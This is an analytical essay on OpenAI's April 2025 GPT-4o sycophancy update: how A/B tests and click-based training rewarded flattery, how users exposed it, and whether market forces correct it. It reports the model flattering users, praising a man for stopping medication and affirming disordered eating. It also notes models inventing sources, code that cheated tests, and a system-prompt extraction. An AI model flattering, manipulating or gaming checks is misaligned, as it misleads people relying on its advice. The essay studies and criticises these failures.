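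The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a reward in training, then judged the result by the same kind of clicks. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, which resemble the side-by-side comparisons in its trials. If a model learns in training to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. Return visits were a more independent measure, since nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it used them as a reward in training.

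Counting how many users prefer each version also ignores how strongly they feel. Imagine a trial with 1,000 users, in which 900 mildly enjoy the new version's praise and would each pay 1 dollar a month to keep it. The other 100 can't stand it and would each pay 12 dollars a month to have the old version back. Together, the users value the old version at 300 dollars a month more than the new one, but a company that asks only which version they prefer will find that the new one wins by 900 to 100.

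The company could misread return visits in the same way. Suppose 60 per cent of each group, or 600 people in total, used the old version on a typical day. With the new version, the share rises to 64 per cent among the 900 and falls to 30 per cent among the 100, which makes 576 plus 30, or 606 people. Total daily use has risen slightly, although it has halved in the smaller group.

That example understates the weakness of the A/B test, because it assumes that everyone the new version harms dislikes it. A man who enjoys being told to quit his job would count among the 900 even if the advice harmed him. Serious harm may also be too rare for a trial to reveal. If a model badly misled one user in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 users would have a 61 per cent chance of including no such case, but the model would mislead about 50,000 of 500 million weekly users.

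The participants in a trial also come from the people who already use the product. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses this mathematically for systems that recommend content. When users differ, the average quality of recommendations and the rate at which users leave can support opposite conclusions about the same change, even if better recommendations would win more users in the long run. One reason is that the new system has not yet affected who uses the product. Similarly, if earlier updates had already made ChatGPT more flattering, as Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates suggests, some people who disliked flattery may have left before the trial of HH began.

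### What the trial says about customers

Market correction depends on dissatisfied customers, but in OpenAI's trial before release, customers seemed satisfied with the flattering version and came back more often. The objections came from OpenAI's own staff, whose quality control might have stopped the update. The company overruled them partly because of the customer data.

Users may have liked HH for its other improvements and put up with the flattery. It differed from the old version in many ways, since engineers had also worked on its science, coding and memory. Lambert raises the possibility that HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found slightly lower demand for chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic than usual. To find out how flattery affected users'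 preferences, OpenAI would have had to compare two versions that differed in little else. HH did beat several other versions from the same project, but nobody outside the company knows how sycophantic those were.

A trial also reproduces market conditions poorly. Its participants had not chosen HH over a competitor or paid extra for it. Because few people were using it, they had little chance to discover that ChatGPT was calling other users geniuses too.

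### Do return visits show that a chatbot is useful?

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, and began closely tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because colleagues who were used to judging research by how impressive it was did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. It was still important that October, when Turley's "Code Orange" memo came with a target for daily users.

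Lambert, however, had spoken to leading people who train models' behaviour at several AI companies, and he says user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He may well be right about them, but if managers choose among finished versions partly by return rates, they select for whatever brings people back, even if no engineer had that aim. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar effect when they kept only the highest-scoring of several answers.

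OpenAI defends return visits as a sign of quality. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that it tracks whether they return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI argues that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to use it for more things and keep subscribing.

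This argument is reasonable for many tasks. A programmer whose code keeps failing will probably try another chatbot, and a return visit takes more commitment than a click. The argument is weaker for advice, because the customer often cannot judge whether the advice is good. If the candle-maker comes back every evening, he evidently values something about the conversations, but it may be the reassurance rather than the advice. He might even need more reassurance because his savings are running out.

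Usage can also rise because a product has become worse. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a field test of Microsoft's search engine Bing in which poor results led people to search more, because they had to keep trying to find what they wanted. Measured by search volume, this looked like success in the short term. Daily return is a better measure than the number of searches, but people whose problems remain unsolved also have a reason to come back the next day.

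It is also unclear whether OpenAI can reward return visits without indirectly rewarding time spent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compares longer and shorter visits to an online content platform. People returned sooner after longer visits at all nine cutoffs tested, which ranged from 2 to 38 minutes. With a 20-minute cutoff, the median difference was about 2.7 hours. This is only a correlation, and people use a chatbot differently from a content platform. But if the pattern holds for ChatGPT, a version that prolongs conversations could also score well on return visits, and Model Behavior had complained that HH was too eager to keep people talking.

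OpenAI had some evidence of its own that people can use ChatGPT heavily without benefiting from it. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots more. But it does mean that frequent use alone is not proof that people are doing well.

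The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-4o was credited with large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Most of those users may have benefited, but OpenAI could not tell from the user counts which people came back because the chatbot fed their delusions.

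By August 2025, OpenAI said it was working on better ways to measure long-term usefulness. It still hasn't published how much more often people returned to HH, or whether the increase came from people seeking coding help or life advice. Investigators may learn this before the public does. In June 2026, Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention.

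## How users noticed and how OpenAI reversed the update

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday, when Altman announced on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users in the trial had liked HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it right away.

By Saturday people were posting screenshots of ChatGPT's compliments. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* records some of the jokes ("glazing" is slang for heaping praise on someone). One screenshot, in which ChatGPT told a user "you're grilling on the surface of the sun right now", got more than 7,000 likes on X in a day. Another, of an overly chatty reply, got more than 26,000 upvotes on Reddit in two days. On Sunday an X user told ChatGPT that it was being sycophantic. According to Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing*, it replied that calling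 this out showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most".

Altman responded on X that Sunday. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025) quotes his post in full. He wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though parts of it were very good, and promised some fixes that day and more during the week. The post had nearly 2 million views within a day, by Know Your Meme's count. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) also quotes him as saying "It glazes too much."

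OpenAI says it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and that by Sunday the model clearly wasn't behaving as the company expected. It doesn't say which of these signals convinced it. If thumbs-down clicks rose that weekend, the feedback buttons helped OpenAI detect the sycophancy, which they had also helped to cause. Otherwise, public ridicule probably did more to change managers' minds, perhaps together with the doubts their own testers had already raised.

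Late on Sunday night OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began replacing HH with an earlier version. That day the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find the cause. "We need to solve it frickin' quickly," Turley remembered thinking. The replacement took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. By late Tuesday everyone was back on the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. Lambert estimates that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

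### The change to the system prompt

A chatbot's answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the text it receives, which includes the system prompt. OpenAI could rewrite the system prompt in one night without changing the weights. But HH had new weights, as Lambert points out, so OpenAI had to move the whole service to a different model to remove it.

OpenAI did not publish either prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had tricked ChatGPT into revealing both (Willison, 2025). The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instead told it to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct, and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

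Comparing the two prompts suggested that the old wording had caused the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had encouraged this idea on Monday when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found "an antidote". On 30 April Willison wrote that he had decided to believe the line about vibes was to blame, because OpenAI had not denied it. He later corrected this because OpenAI had confirmed that the line was not the cause. Other people also reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI used the new prompt as a stopgap while it replaced the model.

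A prompt can discourage a habit, but it cannot undo the training behind it. McLaughlin claimed only that GPT-4o should be "slightly better" by Monday. Adler described a further risk to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. If a company tells a model not to be sycophantic, he said, it might instead teach the model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". The candle-maker's two answers illustrate this. A model that followed the new prompt would have to drop the word "visionary". The prompt also included an instruction to be honest, but a model could avoid every compliment and still not raise the question of how long the candle-maker's savings would last.

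### What ChatGPT told people

Later accounts often repeat the example of a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported this in November 2025 without naming the user. The example is fairly mild, since a polite friend might say the same.

ChatGPT was much more enthusiastic about a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. Willison quoted the user's Reddit post on 30 April. In its title, the user wrote that ChatGPT had called the idea genius and told him to put $30,000 into it. In the reply, ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and said he had clearly thought through production, safety and marketing. The user also shared his prompt so other people could try it.

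Other tests were about health. On Monday 28 April the X account @AISafetyMemes posted a prompt written as if by a man who had stopped taking his medication and left his family because he believed they were sending radio signals through the walls. VentureBeat reprinted the answer, in which ChatGPT wrote "good for you" and said it was proud of him for speaking his truth. That answer would have encouraged a person who really believed these things to stay away from treatment and family.

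In another case, a user pretending to have an eating disorder wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations that celebrated them, which ChatGPT supplied. Bloomberg reported the exchange, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Most of these users were joking or trying to provoke a bad reply, so the examples show what HH could write, but not how often it wrote such things to people who meant what they said. The reports also don't include the previous version's replies to the same prompts, some of which might have been nearly as bad in early April.

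These users also had an advantage over the candle-maker because they were baiting the chatbot with questions they could already answer. They could tell that its advice about a soggy cereal cafe was poor without opening one. In economists' terms, they had turned a credence good into one they could inspect immediately, which works only for questions whose answers are already obvious.

Some people noticed the flattery without deliberately testing ChatGPT for it. When one user said that a vase reminded him of a photograph by Josef Sudek, a Czech photographer, ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, asked for comments on ideas for an outline, and ChatGPT called her material "a game-changer" and praised her "great instincts". She admits that she enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. The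 praise made her suspicious, and she does not say that she found anything wrong with the comments on the outline.

### Praise or bad advice?

The popular jokes were mostly about praise, partly because Know Your Meme collects jokes, and a screenshot of absurd flattery is funnier than one of the chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking medicine. Altman's first description, "sycophant-y and annoying", also fits a problem of manners better than one of safety.

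Commentators were more worried about the advice ChatGPT gave. Willison told Goldman that people might make important decisions based on answers "really just meant to make them feel good about themselves". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours when Altman was removed in 2023, called it dangerous to tune models to please people at all costs. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned about manipulation. Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of the flattery in OpenAI's models for months, but that many also used ChatGPT for advice or therapy, and it seemed dangerous to assure them that they were always right.

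OpenAI's own description changed in a similar way. On 29 April the company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable", and on 2 May it also listed harms such as fuelling anger.

Nearly all the bad advice that people complained about that week was outrageous. The closest case to the candle-maker's is in a Reddit post quoted by VentureBeat, about a friend who was asking ChatGPT about trouble in a relationship. The poster thought ChatGPT had once been quite good at this, but now it told his friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. The poster noticed the problem, but the friend receiving the advice may have been perfectly satisfied with it.

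In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already received a wave of emails from satisfied users of this kind, who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said that this had put the new behaviour "on our radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries treat the emails as an early warning, but they served as one only because someone at OpenAI read them differently from the users who wrote them.

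Critics also disagreed about whether OpenAI had wanted the flattery. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reported that the tech writer Zvi Mowshowitz had accused the company of "optimizing for engagement". Lambert found that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the change on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He thinks they mistook an error in training and testing for malice. The quick withdrawal is consistent with both views, since a company would have good reason to act quickly in either case.

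### Complaints without visible cancellations

These accounts contain no evidence that customers left. VentureBeat, Engadget and Goldman all reported complaints that week but gave no figures for cancelled subscriptions or lost traffic, and neither did Hill and Valentino-DeVries in their much longer investigation. Some customers may still have left, but few outsiders could have measured a small loss over four days, and people who had already paid for the month had little reason to cancel right away.

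OpenAI decided to withdraw HH on Sunday, two days after completing the release. Cancellations could hardly have affected its revenue by then. If the company was protecting its business, it was responding to embarrassment or to the prospect of losing customers later.

Some users did talk about leaving. The Reddit post about the friend's relationship had a title urging people to run AI models on their own computers. But people could avoid HH without leaving OpenAI, because ChatGPT offered six other models. A subscriber who switched to one of those would have kept paying OpenAI. Shear argued that Microsoft's Copilot was becoming sycophantic too, because companies that shape a chatbot's personality with A/B tests will inevitably make it flattering. If he was right, moving to a competitor might not have helped much.

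Other users tried to fix the chatbot themselves. On Sunday a Reddit user published a prompt that people could save in ChatGPT's memory to make GPT-4o "go cold". Goedecke had earlier advised people to pretend that someone else had written their work. These workarounds fall somewhere between leaving a product (exit) and complaining about it (voice). They help the people who know about them, who are also the most likely to complain, while the chatbot goes on flattering everyone else. The workarounds may not have worked very well either. One X user said that the update was ignoring his custom instructions, the standing requests that users can set for all their conversations, and that his non-technical sister was having a hard time trusting ChatGPT.

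Voice, by contrast, is easy to find. Most of it was users talking to each other, though some addressed the company. Engadget reprinted an X post from Sunday that asked when OpenAI would be "pulling the plug" and compared the update to the fiasco over Google's Gemini, which had produced historically inaccurate pictures. One user posted a formal complaint on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, calling the flattery manipulation and demanding accountability. The complaint came after OpenAI's first explanation, so it could not have influenced the withdrawal. It has one like, compared with 26,000 upvotes for the joke, which suggests that a joke can spread much further than a formal complaint.

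The press made the ridicule harder to ignore. By 30 April, several journalists had contacted Willison about the story. He thought the most notable thing about OpenAI's first explanation was that the company had published one at all. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this" in that explanation.

### Which version OpenAI restored

Accounts differ on which version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was GG, the update from late March 2025.

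OpenAI is much more likely to have gone back to GG, the March update, than to a November version. It wrote on 2 May that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version", which fits an update from a month earlier better than one from the previous autumn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also interviewed people who worked at the company, and report that it chose GG because going back further would have lost the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newsletter gives no source for the November date. The date may come from the dated versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers to software developers, which may not match the one in ChatGPT.

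Restoring the November model would have undone several months of changes to ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI went back only as far as GG, accepting some of the flattery to keep the better mathematics and code.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI made about a dozen promises in its two explanations. Some were vague, but the more specific ones addressed particular failures in the release.

| What had gone wrong | What OpenAI promised |
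|---|---|
| It had no test for sycophancy before launch | Add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process |
| Good test results outweighed testers' doubts | Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B results look good |
| Its trial recorded users' clicks and usage but not their reasons | Add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers give direct feedback |
| Training favoured short-term approval | Give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction |
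| Users had little information about the update | Announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations |
| One default personality had to suit everybody | Offer several personalities and more control over them |

Of OpenAI's promises, the one to block launches would most clearly have stopped HH, because it covers "qualitative signals" such as the testers' unease. The sycophancy evaluations might also have stopped HH if they measured praise and poor advice as well as agreement with false statements. Willison was most pleased that OpenAI would finally publish proper release notes, and he compared the 2 May account to a good engineering report after a service failure.

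The alpha phase would let people explain what bothers them, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. But the volunteers would probably resemble the vocal users who spotted the flattery in April, so they would be better at catching overt flattery, such as calling a user a "visionary", than at noticing when a response leaves out a paragraph it should have included.

A choice of personalities could reduce complaints without reducing sycophancy. The users who post screenshots of flattery are the ones who dislike it, and they could turn it off while users who enjoy it kept it. But OpenAI said it would allow such adjustments only where they were "safe and feasible". It also said it would make personal advice a more meaningful part of its safety work. It admitted that such advice had not been a primary focus, though people were using ChatGPT for it far more than they had a year earlier.

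Some people doubted that OpenAI had understood the problem. A writer at The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, suspected that Altman wanted to make the flattery less blatant rather than remove it. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would probably take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a more specific objection in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He had found OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin" and welcomed the second, but he noticed that the company never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward in training. He would have used them only to assess a finished model. OpenAI had said that it was revising how it collected and used feedback, which left it free to keep using clicks as a reward with a different weight.

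## Three readings of the episode

Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI was still rewarding clicks, and he worried more about the next update than the last one. People who agreed on the facts of that week drew three different lessons from them. Some saw a company correcting a mistake within days. Some expected OpenAI to remove only the flattery that people could see. Others thought customers had wanted the flattery and the company had overruled them. Most wrote quick posts that left out some of their reasoning, and several held more than one of these views.

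### Correction worked

The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. Ordinary use exposed a defect that OpenAI's own checks had let through, and it was public within days.
2. Users' complaints and ridicule prompted the repair. No court or regulator had to act.
3. OpenAI withdrew the update at a cost to itself.
4. It then changed its procedures to make a repeat less likely.
5. Therefore customers' reactions can correct sycophancy in a chatbot, and did so here.

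OpenAI itself wrote that its tests would not catch everything and that "real-world use helps us spot problems", giving changes in tone or style as examples. Relying on real-world use is sensible, since hundreds of millions of people will try things that no test set contains. But it means that users suffer from a defect before the company finds it. Tone and style are also the parts of an answer that users can most easily judge.

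The second premise is true but fairly weak. Georgetown Law wrote its brief in response to a later New York Times article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling", and by then OpenAI had long since withdrawn HH. No authority could have acted within four days, so the absence of an order doesn't show that OpenAI didn't fear one.

OpenAI has not said what it lost by withdrawing the update. It gave up HH, a version that users in its own trial had liked, with whatever improvements it contained, and publicly admitted a bad decision. Ynetnews' *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o’s overly obedient behavior* reports that some people inside the company saw the episode as a near-crisis, and that one employee compared it to a magnitude-7 earthquake. Lambert thought OpenAI had handled the response very well, and expected people to keep citing its account as one of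 the best descriptions of how an AI company decides on a release.

Mowshowitz, one of OpenAI's harsher critics, gave the clearest reason to expect more repairs like this. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he wrote that such failures make chatbots so much less useful that companies have a "strong commercial incentive" to fix them in the short to medium term. He even took some comfort from the fact that OpenAI's mistakes were so large and basic, because the company could improve a lot by avoiding them.

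However, he was discussing several failures. OpenAI's o3 model had been inventing sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been writing code that cheated to pass its tests. Customers often discover these faults when they look for the source or run the program on a real task. The candle-maker has no comparable way to check the advice he gets, so a company has less to gain commercially from improving it.

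This reading depends mainly on the fourth link in the chain of market correction, that customers' reactions hurt the firm's business. Users clearly noticed HH and complained about it, but we can only infer the damage to OpenAI's business from how fast the company rolled it back.

In May 2025, the fifth link, a lasting repair, depended on promises. Mowshowitz doubted that they went far enough. He concluded from OpenAI's account that solved problems in these models do not stay solved. He also complained that OpenAI tests for particular failures rather than for worrying behaviour in general, so a new sycophancy test would not catch the next unexpected problem. Two weeks after the rollback, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* reported "little evidence that anything was actually fixed".

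### Only visible sycophancy gets corrected

The day before OpenAI's first explanation, Goedecke wrote that people were misreading the backlash. He thought users objected because the new GPT-4o "isn't good at being sycophantic", at least with engineers who knew AI well, and not because they disliked sycophantic chatbots as such. In his view, it flattered too heavily and broke the illusion.

Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, made a similar point about markets in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter, *AI #114*. Most people prefer sycophantic machines, Bradley wrote, "as long as it is not too obvious", and models had been sycophantic in subtler ways for a long time. He thought the economics pushed companies towards "plausibly deniable flattery".

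The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Customers can prompt a repair only if they know about the defect.
2. What users detected in April was mostly crude praise and absurd endorsements.
3. A company that trains away what users mock may keep what they do not notice.
4. Therefore public complaints may remove overt flattery and leave less visible sycophancy in place.

On this view, the chain fails at the second step, where customers have to notice the defect. The first premise is hard to dispute, although customers can also learn of the defect from a researcher or journalist. The second is mostly right, with exceptions such as the Reddit user who saw ChatGPT urging his friend to end a relationship. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the third premise.

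An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose training scores each answer on users' approval and subtracts one point whenever somebody catches sycophancy in it. The answer that calls the candle-maker visionary gets 0.9 for approval, but people catch half of such answers, so it averages 0.4. The slanted answer without compliments gets 0.8, and people catch it one time in twenty, so it averages 0.75. A candid answer gets 0.6 and loses nothing, so the slanted answer scores highest.

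The penalty moves the highest score from the visionary answer to the slanted one, so the complaints have changed the chatbot's tone without producing honest advice. The candid answer would score highest only if people caught the slant more than four times as often, or if the penalty for each catch were more than four times as large.

Nobody at the company has to intend this. Goedecke calls sycophancy a "dark pattern", a term for designs that trick users into doing things they would rather not do, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Some readers objected that AI companies had not made their models sycophantic on purpose. He thinks they largely had, but he answered that a broken unsubscribe button traps customers even if it broke by accident.

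*AI #114* also contains a good example of sycophancy that most users would have missed. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, had for years preferred one of two approaches to higher category theory, a branch of mathematics. When he discussed them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, he kept getting the reply that his approach might suit his purposes better in some ways, though the other had advantages too. He thought the wording sounded evasive and challenged it. Gemini then produced a mathematical reason why the other approach was the better foundation, and he decided he had been wrong.

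A model might also change its answer under pressure because the user now seems to want a different one. Davidad could judge the new argument because he knew the subject. A beginner would probably have accepted the polite first answer, and could not have told whether the second was better or also just meant to please.

Sycophancy can also influence people without a charming manner. *Personality and Persuasion*, by Ethan Mollick, describes a study in which three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still present three months later. The study was not about sycophancy, since the chatbot argued against what people believed, but it suggests that plain argument can change minds. A chatbot that selects arguments for what a user already thinks could therefore strengthen a mistaken belief without complimenting the user.

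The trouble predated HH. Mowshowitz pointed to reports in Rolling Stone about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. In his *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he says the April update made an older pattern much worse, and he wanted to know how often it happened. Those earlier cases had not led OpenAI to withdraw a model.

A defect that some people notice can also go uncorrected because it isn't visible enough. According to Vox's *When an AI tells you you’re perfect*, people had already remarked that the late-March update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI left that version in place for a month, and later returned to it when HH proved worse. The few early remarks evidently had less effect on OpenAI than a weekend of jokes about HH.

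Koyejo, the Stanford researcher, also told Fortune (2025) that targeted interventions might bring small improvements. Small improvements are roughly what one would expect under this argument if the interventions target whatever users complain about.

The main danger of this reading is that nobody could refute it. Its supporters can say they were right if tests find slanted answers, and that the slant has become better hidden if tests find none. To avoid this, they would have to choose a measure in advance, such as how often a chatbot leaves out the main objection to a user's plan, as judged by someone who knows the field.

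### The market favoured the flattery

The most pessimistic argument begins with the trial that OpenAI ran before the release:

1. Users in the trial preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it.
2. Approval and return visits are how most customers reward a chatbot company.
3. OpenAI withdrew HH because public ridicule and its managers' judgement overrode those results.
4. Therefore the market favoured the flattery, and something else stopped it.

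This reading contradicts the hopeful one at the fourth link, the claim that customers' reactions hurt OpenAI's business. On this view, customers as a whole were helping the business, and the complaints came from a vocal minority.

Shear's criticism of the training supports the argument. In a post quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he wrote that OpenAI's way of using user feedback "will inevitably lead to further issues like this one". He argued that a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems might cheat and produce some technically correct but useless answers, while a model rewarded through user metrics will learn to manipulate the users. He was writing about training methods, not markets, but the same objection applies to a company that judges a finished model by how much its customers like it.

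Daniel Paleka extends the worry to the A/B tests themselves in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*. Making the model more helpful can bring people back, but that is hard. It is easier to make the model agree with users, suggest another question after answering theirs, or hide its ignorance so that they don't try a competitor. If a company releases only the updates that improve retention, it will keep changes of this kind.

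Paleka, however, did not expect such trials to have shaped models much so far, because each gives the company only one bit of information, a yes or no. He counted five announced updates affecting his own use of ChatGPT in October 2025. At that rate, a year of trials would supply at most 60 bits, whereas Meta trained its model of users' heart reactions on a million examples. Feedback used directly in training therefore probably has more influence, though Paleka thought trials might become more important after OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that runs them, in September 2025.

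There is also some testimony that customers punish candour. Goedecke quotes Mikhail Parakhin, whom he describes as an AI insider, on his team's first attempt to give a chatbot memory. The team considered letting users see the profiles the system kept of them, but people reacted so badly to descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies" that the team hid the profiles. Parakhin said this was the reason for the "extreme sycophancy" in training. This is one man's recollection in a short post. Most people would resent an unrequested diagnosis, but it doesn't follow that they would resent being told their savings might run out.

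Goedecke describes how flattery could keep customers even after it had harmed them. Suppose ChatGPT convinces a man that his essay is groundbreaking. He publishes it, people ignore or criticise it, and he goes back to ChatGPT for comfort, which draws him further in. Here a bad experience would increase demand, whereas economists expect it to drive customers away. Goedecke offers this as a possibility and does not measure how often it happens.

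An observation by the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy fits this account. In a post reprinted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he wrote that when HH came out, strangers began sending him at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" per day as usual. He called this purely anecdotal. People who wrote such theories with ChatGPT's encouragement probably would not have complained about that encouragement.

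### Is ridicule a market force?

The obvious reply is that complaints and reputation are part of the market too, as Hirschman's account of voice implies. A company that withdraws a product because jokes about it threaten future sales is responding to customers, even if none have left yet.

On this view, OpenAI received conflicting feedback from customers and acted on what the better informed ones said. Unlike the people in the trial, users that weekend could compare screenshots. Lambert quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company has measured the wrong thing.

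This reply works against the claim that "the market" wanted flattery, as if customers had only one opinion. But it goes too far if it counts every kind of embarrassment as market pressure, because almost any reason OpenAI might have had for withdrawing HH then becomes a market reason. The company may have feared losing subscribers, which plainly counts. But it may also have feared politicians, or its managers may simply have thought the model was treating people badly.

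Some evidence supports the last of these. OpenAI wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", and Lambert believes OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over engagement, even if this limits its business. But the managers had overruled their own testers before the launch, which suggests publicity mattered, whatever they privately thought.

Publicity depends on who complains, and the people who mocked HH were not a fair sample of its users. Goedecke pointed out that developers on Twitter do not represent most of OpenAI's customers and that only the company knew how the rest felt. If the same number of people had disliked HH but said nothing publicly, OpenAI might well have kept it.

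Complaints made through the feedback buttons can backfire. *AI #114* repeats a story that a GPT model stopped replying in Croatian because Croatian users clicked thumbs-down more often than others. The person who posted the story gave no evidence. If it is true, dissatisfied customers complained in the only way the screen offered and got a worse product.

Competition could make chatbots more flattering or less. Competing for users' time would favour a chatbot that pleases them. Lambert counts Character.AI, CHAI and Meta AI among ChatGPT's major competitors, and according to Goedecke, power users of Character.AI spend ten hours or more a day role-playing with its chatbots. Longer conversations cost OpenAI money, but Lambert regards ChatGPT's extensive use as its biggest advantage, one the company has to protect.

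Companies nevertheless have some freedom to resist. Bradley thought Anthropic had been "admirably restrained so far". Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #114* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was neither a liar nor a sycophant but had few fans, which he attributed mostly to Google's poor marketing and partly to o3 being more useful. Its lack of fans suggests that being less sycophantic was not enough to win customers over, but given his explanations, it is not evidence that they were holding out for flattery.

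### Why one rollback settles so little

Each side can point to the same rollback because it leaves out a number that nobody knows. Let n be the chance that customers notice when an update makes a chatbot more sycophantic, and r the chance that the company repairs the defect once they have noticed. Then

chance of repair through customers = n × r

A company's own tests might catch other defects, but that would be quality control, so the formula leaves it out.

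Suppose a company releases ten updates that each make its chatbot more sycophantic. Users notice and mock one of them, and the company fixes it within days. People who follow the news see one defect and one repair, but the other nine updates are still in the product, so the actual repair rate is 10 per cent. That rate would rise only if people noticed more of the defects, not if the company responded to complaints faster.

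The April rollback raises the estimate of r, the chance that a noticed defect is repaired, but one case doesn't prove much. Someone who starts by treating every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely would expect it to be 1/2. After s repairs in k noticed cases, the standard estimate on that assumption is (s + 1) / (k + 2), so one repair in one case raises it to 2/3. The overall chance of repair then rises from 45 to 60 per cent if customers notice 90 per cent of such defects, but only from 5 to about 7 per cent if they notice 10 per cent.

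The late-March update makes even that modest gain uncertain. Some people noticed its flattery, and OpenAI did not withdraw it. If it counts as a second noticed case, the estimate returns to 1/2, from (1 + 1) / (2 + 2). Whether it should count depends on how many people must notice a defect before the company could be expected to respond.

The rollback shows that n is above zero for flattery as blatant as HH's. But blatant flattery is also the most embarrassing kind to leave alone, so r is probably higher too. A company that acts within days when millions of people are laughing at its chatbot might do nothing when three researchers report that the chatbot's business advice is slanted.

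Estimating n would require testing for sycophancy in the versions that nobody complained about. There may be many of these, since Paleka did not know how many silent changes there were beyond those he counted in October 2025. Many updates probably had no effect on sycophancy, and some may have reduced it. If a test of every version found that five had increased it, and users had noticed one of those five, n would be about one in five. OpenAI is in the best position to run this test because it has the models.

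Outsiders also don't know how careful OpenAI had been. John Pressman, quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, wrote that the company might have taken every reasonable step or might have been foolish, and that the first would be the bad news. A careless company can learn to take more care, but if OpenAI was already careful when it released HH, more effort of the same kind may not prevent the next failure. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's disclosures showed serious carelessness in the decision to release HH, but revealed less about how the sycophancy got into the model.

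### Four questions that divide the readings

Later evidence can separate these views where the rollback cannot. Each would lead one to expect different answers to four questions.

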